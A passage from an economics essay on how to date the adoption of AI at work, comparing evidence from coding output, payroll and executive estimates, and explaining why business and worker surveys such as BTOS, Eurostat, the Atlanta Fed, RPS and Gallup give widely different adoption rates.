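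The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without commenting.

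The company handed much of the checking to software, which kept it from cancelling out the gain in the break-even formula. It is hard to tell whether the checking still catches as many failures. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and merging an AI-written change didn't make a bug fix more likely than a new feature in the following two weeks. Both measures would miss a fault that surfaces a year later.

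Monthly spending on Claude Code rose even as prices fell, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. At the accounting firm's rate of $60 an hour, $856 equals about 14 hours of staff time a month, which is small compared with a doubling of output but substantial compared with a 14% gain.

These records also help test reports that coding agents became useful in November 2025. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that month. Yet AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after that release. This comparison is weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the time of Opus 4.6, and it can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once.

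### More code, few more releases

A pull request is only a step towards software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which tools. Many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately, so the researchers compared each new user with someone who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier.

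The estimates cover three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
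| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain is smaller for measures closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a very poor replacement for a reviewer's time.

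A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code that reaches a stage and L the human effort spent there, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage's output is

[½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³]^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (L) both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Tripling the code raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Past a certain point, the firm gains almost nothing from a faster coding agent but a good deal from an extra hour of reviewing or from work that needs less review.

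Code completion raised commits by about 40% but releases by only 10%, an increase few managers would have noticed. When AI became useful to programmers therefore depends on whether one measures commits or releases.

Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has grown sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, but the researchers can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and a count of releases counts a major new version the same as a minor fix, so the 30% may understate what firms gained from the tools.

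### Pay and accounts

Most office work leaves no such record, so researchers use payroll data and managers' estimates. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish payroll data and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. Two years after the launch, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result held for daily users and for people who reported large gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also hired and lost staff at similar rates to other workplaces.

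The tools may still have been useful. An accountant who saves ten minutes on a letter and spends them on another client works the same hours for the same pay. Most users seem to have done something like this, since 85% said they put the time they saved into other tasks. The study couldn't tell whether their firms produced more as a result, because its data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. The survey is also from late 2024, before the agents of 2025.

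Chief financial officers report modest gains from AI, and the median firm spent little on it in 2025. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta added questions on AI to their regular survey of chief financial officers in late 2025. The *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes 734 responses, including some from supplementary samples. About 59% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. But the median amount in 2025 was only $2,000. For the median workforce of 118 people, that is about $17 each for the year, less than one month of a $30 seat. A later summary by the same researchers, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), calls adoption "widespread but shallow".

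On average, the finance chiefs thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, although at least half reported no gain. Baslandze and colleagues calculated a gain of 0.6% from the revenue growth that the same people reported. For 2026, the finance chiefs expected a gain of 3.0%, and the revenue calculation gave 1.8%.

The British results look similar. According to Ingham, half of adopters reported modest productivity gains, and 64% saw no immediate effect on costs. Only 14% of businesses rated their AI tools as highly or critically important.

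### A dip before the gains, or a weaker tool

When firms adopt a technology with many uses, they often spend a lot of staff time on training, moving data and changing procedures before they see much benefit. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve after its shape on a chart.

Suppose the accounting firm's ten people work a total of 1,600 hours a month. For six months they spend 50 hours a month setting up the tool and learning to use it, and save only 20. Output per hour falls by about 2%. After that the set-up work stops and they save 60 hours a month, which raises output per hour to nearly 4% above its original level. The firm makes up the lost hours by the end of the ninth month. A researcher who measured output in month six would find that the tool lowers it, although the same model raises it later.

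On this view, the missing gains are a matter of timing. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some Danish workplaces may still have been in the trough, since many workers were busy integrating chatbots or checking their output. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that good management practices are more closely associated with British firms' use of AI than with their use of other technologies. In particular, firms that are good at setting targets are more likely to adopt AI. This would make sense if AI requires a lot of reorganising, though well-run firms might also just be quicker to try new things.

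The rival explanation is that the tools are less useful in real work than tests suggest, perhaps because offices seldom supply the full context that tests do. In METR's first trial, experienced developers took longer with AI on projects they had known for years. Neither legal review nor an unfamiliar filing system held them up, so a slow employer probably doesn't explain the result. The J-curve also explains the dip only if the investment is large, and $2,000 a year is small, although that figure may leave out the hours that staff spend working things out for themselves.

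Managers' reasons for not investing in AI don't settle whether the technology or their own firms held them back. Among the firms in the finance chiefs' survey that hadn't invested in AI in 2025, 42% called the technology immature and 33% were uncertain what it could do. But 36% said their workforce was untrained and 36% had privacy concerns, which are problems a firm can deal with itself. Only 18% thought AI was too expensive.

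A slow increase in the number of AI tools that firms use doesn't show that they were disappointed with AI. Hale (2026), in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*, reports that the average number of AI tools in use rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. Firms may have added few tools because they were disappointed, or because they were satisfied with a single chatbot that could do more each year.

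If firms were the bottleneck, gains should grow as a firm reorganises while keeping the same model; if models were, gains should jump when a better one arrives, before anyone changes a procedure. Demirer and colleagues found that developers' gains tracked the timing of major model launches, which favours the model explanation. A study by He and colleagues found no such jump, and found larger gains among people who had used AI more. But when it followed the average developer over time, the gain changed little: it was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. Better models also arrived during those months and may account for some of the small overall rise.

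For coding, I think both obstacles were real and came one after the other. In early 2025 the agents held back many experienced developers, and by spring 2026 the supply of reviewers mattered more. The evidence for ordinary office work is much weaker. The payroll study can't measure output, and the finance chiefs' figures are mostly estimates by people who have reason to hope their money was well spent.

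A better test would randomise help with reorganising work as well as the tool. Every firm would get the same licences, and a random half would also get help with connecting documents, training staff and deciding who checks what. Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot randomised only the licences. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, workers' readiness to take up the offer depended heavily on their firm. This suggests that the firm is one cause of delay, but because firms' arrangements were not randomised, it can't show how much sooner better arrangements would have led to routine use.

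## Surveys that ask firms

Company logs and payroll records track particular firms closely. To date adoption across a whole economy, researchers ask thousands of firms whether they use AI, and the results differ widely. The Census Bureau's figure of 18% of American firms at the end of 2025 would mean that AI had yet to reach most employers, while the Atlanta Fed's 78% suggests that it had reached the employers of most workers some time earlier.

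### How the Census Bureau's survey works

For BTOS, the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with paid employees and divides it into six panels. Every two weeks it contacts one panel of about 200,000, so each business hears from the Bureau every 12 weeks, four or five times before the Bureau draws a new sample. Answering is voluntary, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, and about 20,000 businesses reply each time.

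The 180,000 businesses that don't reply are a bigger worry than sampling error, which is small with 20,000 replies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10%. If 18% of the businesses that reply use AI and 30% of the rest do, the true rate is almost 29%. The survey could just as well overstate AI use. About a tenth of those who reply tick "do not know", and the Bureau includes them in the total when it calculates the rate. Leaving them out would raise an 18% rate to 20%, and treating them all as users would raise it to about 28%.

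The series starts at 3.7% in September 2023, according to the economist Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Schneider's *Companies using AI have nearly doubled* (2024) gives 5.4% for February 2024, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) gives 10% for late October 2025. The later figures in the table come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, where the consultancy Kent Applied reproduces the Bureau's results for each wave.

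| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | The same | 5.4% |
| October 2025 | The same | 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 5 April 2026 | The same | 19.8% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
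| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | The same | 25.0% |

The Bureau asks only about the last two weeks, so a firm that tries AI and then stops using it drops out of the count. In early 2024, about 14% of firms using AI told the Bureau they didn't expect to continue. Others kept using tools they distrusted. Erik Paul, chief operating officer of a software company in Orlando, told Schneider in May 2024 that he had been using AI for about a year, partly to help write compliance paperwork. He called it integral to the working day but said nobody could ever blindly copy and paste what it wrote. His company had adopted AI by 2023, even though it had to check the output every time.

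The Bureau also asks whether a business expects to use AI within six months, and early on firms were too optimistic. In the third quarter of 2023 their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. By late 2025 their forecasts were much more accurate, with just over 20% expecting to be using AI within six months and just over 21% doing so.

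### A question that changed twice

The U.S. Census Bureau deliberately made its original wording, "in producing goods or services", narrow so that it would record significant use. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts that kind of use with simple tasks such as drafting emails. By that standard, the accounting firm's partner was right to answer no.

When the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 to ask about AI use "in any of its business functions", the rate went from 10% to 17.3% within weeks. Hardly any of that increase can be new use, since the rate had been rising by only about four percentage points a year. The size of the jump depended on what a sector sells. Allen's figures imply that professional services went from about 23% to 33%, and manufacturing from about 5% to 12%. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce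 its service, but a factory that drafts letters with AI isn't using it to produce its goods.

The date when one in ten American businesses used AI therefore depends on the survey's wording. It was October 2025 under the old question but may have been autumn 2024 under the broader one. By Allen's figures, the rate under the old question was about 5.7% in September 2024. If the broader question had raised that rate by the same proportion as it did a year later, the result would have been close to 10%. However, the ratio between the two rates ran from 1.5 in professional services to 2.6 in manufacturing, and nobody measured it in 2024.

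Ramp (2026), which sells corporate payment cards and publishes its own adoption index, reports that a Census economist had opposed changing the question because it meant starting the series again. Ramp supported the change because much American work happens in the back office, and any effect on productivity will probably start there. Both positions are reasonable. The Bureau could have addressed both by asking half of each panel the old question for a few months, which would have shown how to convert the old figures into new ones.

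In the second change, made on 19 October 2026 to comply with an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, with the old name in brackets. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether the new wording would confuse people. The Bureau also replaced its old examples, which were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, with a list that includes generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. Respondents at an office that only uses ChatGPT may now find it easier to see that the question applies to them, even if the new name puts them off.

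So far the new wording seems to have made little difference. The rate dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first wave that used it, but consecutive waves survey different panels. When the panel in that first wave had last answered, 12 weeks earlier, 21.8% said yes, so its rate had risen by 2.4 points. The next panel's rate rose by 2.6 points over 12 weeks. In the four waves before the change, the 12-week rises were between 2.1 and 3.2 points.

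### What the firms use it for

Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Bureau added a longer set of questions, and about 117,000 businesses replied. Their answers show why the original wording missed so much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 52% of the firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions where firms were least likely to use it. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

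The Bureau also asked what workers did with generative AI. Writing and editing, which includes the accounting firm's reminder letters, was the most common use at 85%, followed by searching for information or technical help at 50% and analysing documents at 47%.

Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms said they used AI in a business function. Bonney and colleagues found that some workers used AI at firms that had not adopted it, and that some firms had adopted AI without workers using it for their tasks. The second can happen when, for example, a firm has an automatic chatbot on its website that no employee touches. For dating adoption, this means that a firm can count as an adopter under one question but not the other, even in the same questionnaire.

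Use at this level had little effect on staffing. When the Bureau asked how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. The figures from two years earlier were almost the same. About two-thirds of users said they used AI only to help with tasks, not to replace any.

### Europe's apparent lead

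In 2025 European firms seemed to be well ahead of American firms in using AI. The latest annual figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, show that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI that year, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2021. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports a range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The American figure in autumn 2025 was 10%. Yet surveys of workers found more AI use in the United States than in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with American firms being slower to adopt it.

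The questionnaires explain most of the puzzle. Eurostat asks firms whether they use any of eight technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition and language generation, for any purpose. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and four other economists point out that production accounts for only 21% of the uses that European firms report, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organising the business. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

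In early 2025 about 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. Bick and his coauthors used the European relationship between this measure and AI use for any purpose to predict what share of American firms would have reported using AI if asked the broader question. They predicted 34%, about the same as the rate in the Netherlands.

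When the Bureau changed its wording, the measured rate was 17%, half of what the economists had predicted from data that were already several months old. Predicting from the October 2025 rate instead gives 45.4%, which is even further off. Firm size doesn't explain the shortfall, since leaving out American firms with fewer than ten employees barely changes the result. The economists suspect that people remember more when they see a list of technologies than when they answer one general question. American firms may also have read the old question loosely and counted some office work as production, which would have left less for the new wording to add.

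The wording therefore explains why Europe looked ahead, but it doesn't give a reliable American figure on the European definition. Eurostat's 20% and the Bureau's 17% to 18% for late 2025 are too close, and were measured too differently, to show which economy is ahead. Eurostat's headline figure is also a poor guide to when firms adopted generative AI, because only 8.8% of European firms used AI to generate written or spoken language.

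### Asking executives

Central banks and a university have asked senior managers a similar question and found much higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes four surveys run between November 2025 and January 2026 by the Atlanta Fed in the United States, the Bank of England in Britain, the Bundesbank in Germany and Macquarie University in Australia. The share of firms using AI averages 69% across the four countries.

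| Country | Using any of the listed AI technologies |
|---|---|
| United States | 78% |
| United Kingdom | 71% |
| Germany | 65% |
| Australia | 59% |

The executives picked from a list: text generation with language models, data processing with machine learning, visual content creation, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles, or other. Text generation was the most common, at 41% of firms on average, so well over a third of the firms counted as AI users did not use it. Allen's 78% figure for the United States is weighted by employment.

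In Britain, the only country where the researchers had asked before, the share of firms using any of these technologies rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the turn of the year. But across the four countries, 75% of executives thought their firms would be using AI within the next three years, only six points more than the share already using it.

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28% didn't use it at all in a typical week, another 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Around nine in ten said it had had no effect on employment or on sales per employee at their firm over the past three years. The date these firms adopted AI would be quite a poor guide to when their managers began using it routinely, let alone to when it brought benefits.

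### How much weighting explains

Allen thinks weighting accounts for a considerable share of the gap between BTOS and the executive survey, because large firms use AI more. TechInformed, reporting on his figures, wrote that the size distribution "helps reconcile" 18% with 78%, but it helps less than one might expect. The table combines Allen's figures for firm size with the BTOS adoption rates that Willison calculated for the 12 weeks to early October 2026. The 23% for the smallest firms is a rough average of the rates for Willison's four narrower size groups.

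| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Using AI | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | 23% | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | About 23% | About 34% |

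Weighting by employment raises the rate by 11 points, but it is still less than half of 78%. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, the employment-weighted rate would be only 68%. That calculation uses the smaller firms' rates from autumn 2026, almost a year after the Atlanta Fed asked its question.

Four size groups are crude, because a firm of 300 and a firm of 40,000 fall into the same one. The Bureau can weight each business individually, which gave 32% for the winter of 2025–26, 1.8 times the unweighted 18%. The ratio was also 1.8 in February 2024, when the executive survey's researchers put the unweighted rate at 5% and the weighted rate at 9%. Applying that ratio to the 23% in the table gives about 41%, so the largest employers probably add something that the four groups hide, but not nearly enough.

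The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives supports the same conclusion. With every firm in the sample counted equally, 69.4% use AI. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 27.4% of the sample. Even if all of them used AI, about 58% of the smaller firms would also have to use it to reach 69.4%. In BTOS, the rate for those smaller firms was about 20% at the time. The two surveys disagree about ordinary small and medium-sized firms, and reweighting can't reconcile them.

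The BTOS headline rate is firm-weighted, so it barely reflects changes among large firms. If the share of large firms using AI rose from 40.7% to 100%, the headline rate would rise by about half a point, which is less than it often moves between waves. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but not measurably among smaller ones, and the overall rate stayed between 17% and 20%. A date based on the headline rate alone would mostly reflect adoption by shops, restaurants and small offices, including the barbers and dry cleaners that the Bureau's researchers thought might not yet see a use for AI.

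### Where the rest of the gap comes from

The Bureau's longer questionnaire overlapped with the Atlanta Fed's November 2025 survey, which makes it possible to roughly break down the 60-percentage-point gap between 18% and 78%.

| What changes | Rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS: firms using AI in a business function | 18% | |
| Count workers instead of firms | 32% | 14 points |
| Ask whether workers use AI for their tasks | 41% | 9 points |
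| Ask the Atlanta Fed's executives about text generation with language models | 54% | 13 points |
| Add the other technologies on the executives' list | 78% | 24 points |

Weighting plausibly accounts for about a quarter of the gap, though the size of each step depends on the order in which they are taken. The largest part comes from naming other technologies. The Census definition of AI also includes machine learning and image processing, but a respondent may overlook invoice-sorting software when asked a general question and will probably think of it when the question lists it. For generative AI, 54% is the more relevant figure, and it differs by only 13 points from the closest BTOS figure.

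Those 13 points may come from differences in who answers the surveys. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives have the best view of what their firms do, and this seems right for a firm's own purchases and policies. In a large company, the person who fills in a Census form may know little about the marketing department. Allen doubts that this matters much, because respondents who don't know mostly say so. Executives may also miss what their staff do without permission, but that would lower their figure.

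The sample may also explain the difference. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone, checks who they are and doesn't pay them, and about 1,000 answer each month. This helps keep out the impostors that paid online surveys of executives can attract, who make up as many as 80% of respondents in one estimate that the researchers cite. The researchers also show that the panel's reports of sales and employment have tracked official figures for a decade. But the panel could still contain too many firms that like new technology. Executives who will answer a monthly questionnaire for years are not typical of small business owners. BTOS also has an unknown bias, because nine in ten firms don't reply.

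Executives may also overstate their firms' AI use to look modern. Allen notes that firms may have hidden their AI use early on because of security worries, and that leaders now face pressure to report it. Some of the growth since 2023 could therefore reflect greater willingness to report AI use. The executives' other answers suggest that this effect isn't large, since those who wanted to impress the central bank could also have claimed productivity gains, and 89% reported none. However, it is easier to tick a box for text generation than to invent a sales figure.

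McKinsey's annual survey asks a question close to the Bureau's, so it shows most clearly how the result depends on who answers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. In the three BTOS waves closest to those dates, 20.6% of American businesses said they had used it in any function.

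McKinsey's rate is higher than the Bureau's partly because over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Size can't explain the whole gap, because even among very large American firms in information, professional services and finance, the Bureau's rate was only 50% to 60% in the winter. McKinsey also surveys individuals, so several respondents could come from one company. People who answer a management consultancy's questions about AI are probably more interested in it than most.

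McKinsey's headline measure also can't rise much further, having gone from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*. Measures of how far firms have taken AI are still changing. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that 44% of the organisations using AI were scaling it across the business in 2026, up from 38%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of large organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller ones stayed at 22%. Dating adoption by the headline measure would suggest that AI had reached almost all firms by 2025, even though the figures for agents suggest that adoption had only begun.

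The date when one firm in five was using AI therefore depends on the survey. It is spring 2026 in BTOS, where the rate first passed 20% in the two weeks to 17 May, and 2025 in Eurostat's data. British executives had already reported three times that rate in early 2025. The nearest American estimate for generative AI alone is the Atlanta Fed's 54%. The Atlanta Fed asked that question only once, so the result can show that firms had adopted generative AI by November 2025, but not when they began.

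## Surveys that ask workers

The accounting firm's junior had used a personal chatbot account every week since March 2023 without telling anyone, so a survey of his employer would have missed him. A partner filling in a Census form in September 2023 would have said in good faith that the firm did not use AI. A pollster who interviewed the junior that month would have recorded a weekly user, nine months before the firm bought its seats.

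Surveys of workers can catch use that managers don't know about or haven't approved, often called shadow AI. Estimates of how common it is depend on which survey of firms one uses. In November 2025, about 35% of American workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. By the Census Bureau's figures, firms that use AI employ 32% of workers. If half of those workers use it themselves, they account for 16 of the 35 points, and more than half of all users work at firms that hadn't reported using AI. The Atlanta Fed's figure for language models is 54%. Under the same assumption, workers at those firms account for 27 points, and under a quarter of users work at firms that hadn't reported using AI.

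Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, though he thinks it may remain a problem for firms. The economists writing for the St. Louis Fed considered the same explanation for a wider gap, when 35% to 40% of workers but only 5% to 7% of firms reported using AI. They attributed most of that gap to measurement.

Workers are no better than managers at noticing AI built into other software. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives autocomplete as an example of AI that their answers can miss.

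Workers also know little about what their employers have bought. *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, by the polling company Gallup, reports that 44% of American employees said in mid-2025 that their organisation had begun integrating AI. Gallup then added "don't know" to the possible answers, and by the end of the year the share saying yes was 38%, judging by the figures in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Firms are unlikely to have dropped AI in those months, so some of the earlier answers were probably guesses. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that one employee in five still didn't know in spring 2026.

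### The Real-Time Population Survey

The most detailed American series on generative AI at work comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods. Each quarter the survey company Qualtrics surveys about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 from a panel of about 15 million people who signed up online, and pays them roughly $1.65 to $2.75 each. Qualtrics sets quotas for characteristics including sex, age, education and income. The economists copy many of their questions from the government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, and weight the answers to match it.

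They added questions on generative AI in August 2024. They define it as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The first column of figures in the table comes from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's database. The others come from Allen, whose yearly changes give the figures for late 2024, and from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

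| Quarter | Use it for their job | Used it for work last week | Used it daily last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 (August) | 33.3% | 28.2% | |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | | |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | | |
| Q3 2025 (August) | 37.4% | | |
| Q4 2025 (November) | 40.7% | 35.2% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 (February) | 43.4% | | |
| Q2 2026 (May) | 45.2% | 39.2% | |

People who join a paid online panel are probably more comfortable with new software than most, but two checks are fairly reassuring. The RPS closely matches official figures on hours, earnings and working from home, none of which Qualtrics used to pick respondents. Its rate of ChatGPT use also agrees with a survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access. Neither check directly covers AI use at work.

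The dip at the end of 2024 may be noise. With about 3,500 workers in a wave, the margin of error is at least 1.6 points either way, so two waves can easily differ by two points even when nothing has changed.

Revisions to survey estimates can change the apparent date of adoption. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists' main paper on the survey, put work use in August 2024 at 28.0% in an early draft. FRED now gives 33.3% for the same wave, a revision larger than the growth over the following year. For late 2024, one version of the paper (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) put use in the previous week at 23%, and another (Bick and colleagues) put it at 27%. A reader of the early draft would therefore have dated the point at which a third of workers used generative AI later than the current figures do.

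### Gallup, Hartley and the European survey

Gallup's series starts in 2023, before the RPS added its questions. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI of any kind in their role and counts anyone who uses it at least a few times a year as a user. More than 22,000 people typically answer each wave online. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling instead of letting people sign up.

The table's 2023 figures come from Gallup and The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*. The August 2025 figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, the late 2025 figures from Fortune (2026) and Kemp, and the newest figures from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

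| When | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | About 25% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

At the end of 2025, three surveys with quite different designs agreed about daily use. Gallup and the RPS both found that 12% of workers used generative AI daily. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, put the share of workers using it at all in the mid-to-high 30s. Allen reports that a third of those users used it daily, which is also about 12% of all workers. The surveys agreed much less about any use, which was 46% in Gallup's survey and 41% in the RPS. People probably find it easier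 to say whether they use something every day than whether trying it a couple of times makes them a user.

The agreement doesn't extend back to 2024. Gallup found that 4% of employees used AI daily in mid-2024, while the RPS found about 9% at the end of that year. Daily use reached one worker in ten in early 2025 according to the RPS, and in August 2025 according to Gallup. One possible reason is that the RPS's online panel included more early enthusiasts, and other workers have since been catching up. But the RPS matches random-sample surveys on ChatGPT use, which counts against this explanation. The surveys may just define "daily" differently.

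The surveys don't agree on whether use at work is rising or falling either. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the latest figures from Hartley and colleagues show it falling, while Gallup and the RPS show it still rising towards 50%. The two rising series probably deserve more weight than the falling one, particularly because Gallup's samples are so large.

The best early figure for Europe comes from the European Working Conditions Survey, which Henseke (2026) analyses in *From Exposure to Adoption*. Interviewers spoke in person with about 36,600 randomly chosen workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024, for an average of 45 minutes each. Across Europe, 12% of workers used generative AI for their job, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter.

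That is far below the RPS's 33% in August 2024, but the two surveys covered different countries, months and age groups, and one was done in person and the other online. A single survey also can't show when the 12% started. In British surveys that Henseke cites, the share of workers using AI software rose from 15% to 24% between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024. At that rate, interviews in January and June would have given noticeably different results.

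### Which design choices move the figure

Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, reviewed 16 surveys for the Federal Reserve and found rates of AI use at work from about 5% to about 40% as of mid-2024. Surveys of firms covered that whole range, while surveys of workers found rates from 20% to 40%. Crane and colleagues attribute part of the spread to how researchers measured use, and report rapid growth in every survey with more than one wave.

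The share of workers counted as users can depend heavily on the period a question covers. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 51.8% had at some point used generative AI for work, but only 37.4% had done so in the previous week. The "ever used" share also rarely falls, since someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up on it still counts as a user.

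Surveys also differ in whom they count in the total. Hartley and colleagues' "33% daily" is a share of users, while Gallup's 12% is a share of all workers, so the gap between the figures doesn't mean that the surveys contradict each other.

Examples in a survey question can raise or lower the reported rate of AI use. Naming ChatGPT reminds people of use they might have forgotten, but a worker who uses AI only through her email's automatic summaries may decide that the question doesn't apply to her.

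Even two figures from the same pollster may be inconsistent. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, a figure from a two-year study by Gallup, Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund. Two months earlier, Gallup's tracker found that 32% used it a few times a week, though that stricter test should give a lower number. The study probably includes older answers, which could explain its lower figure.

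### From any use to routine use

Gallup's surveys allow a rough estimate of how far routine use of AI lags behind adoption. In spring 2023, 21% of employees used AI at least a few times a year. The share using it at least a few times a week passed 21% in about July 2025, some two years later. The lag looks similar at 32%. Frequent use reached that level in August 2026, and a straight line between Gallup's 2023 and 2025 figures puts any use there in about summer 2024. If growth was speeding up, as Gallup's chart suggests, any use reached 32% somewhat later and the lag is a little under two years.

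The lag is longer for daily use, which stood at 16% in August 2026, up six points in a year. At that pace, daily use will reach 21% in mid-2027, four years after use of any frequency reached that level.

The RPS gives a much shorter lag, but for a weaker standard. The share who said they used generative AI for their job passed 35% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share who had used it in the previous week passed 35% in November, about six months later. The weekly figure is closer to a measure of current use than of routine use, because it counts someone who asked a chatbot one question that week.

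These lags are distances between two curves, so they don't show how long a typical person takes to go from first trying AI to using it habitually. Some people who use AI a few times a year will never need it more often. By August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and 8% to 17% in the other seven industries. A single date for routine use across the workforce would be too late for programmers and too early for nearly all shop workers.

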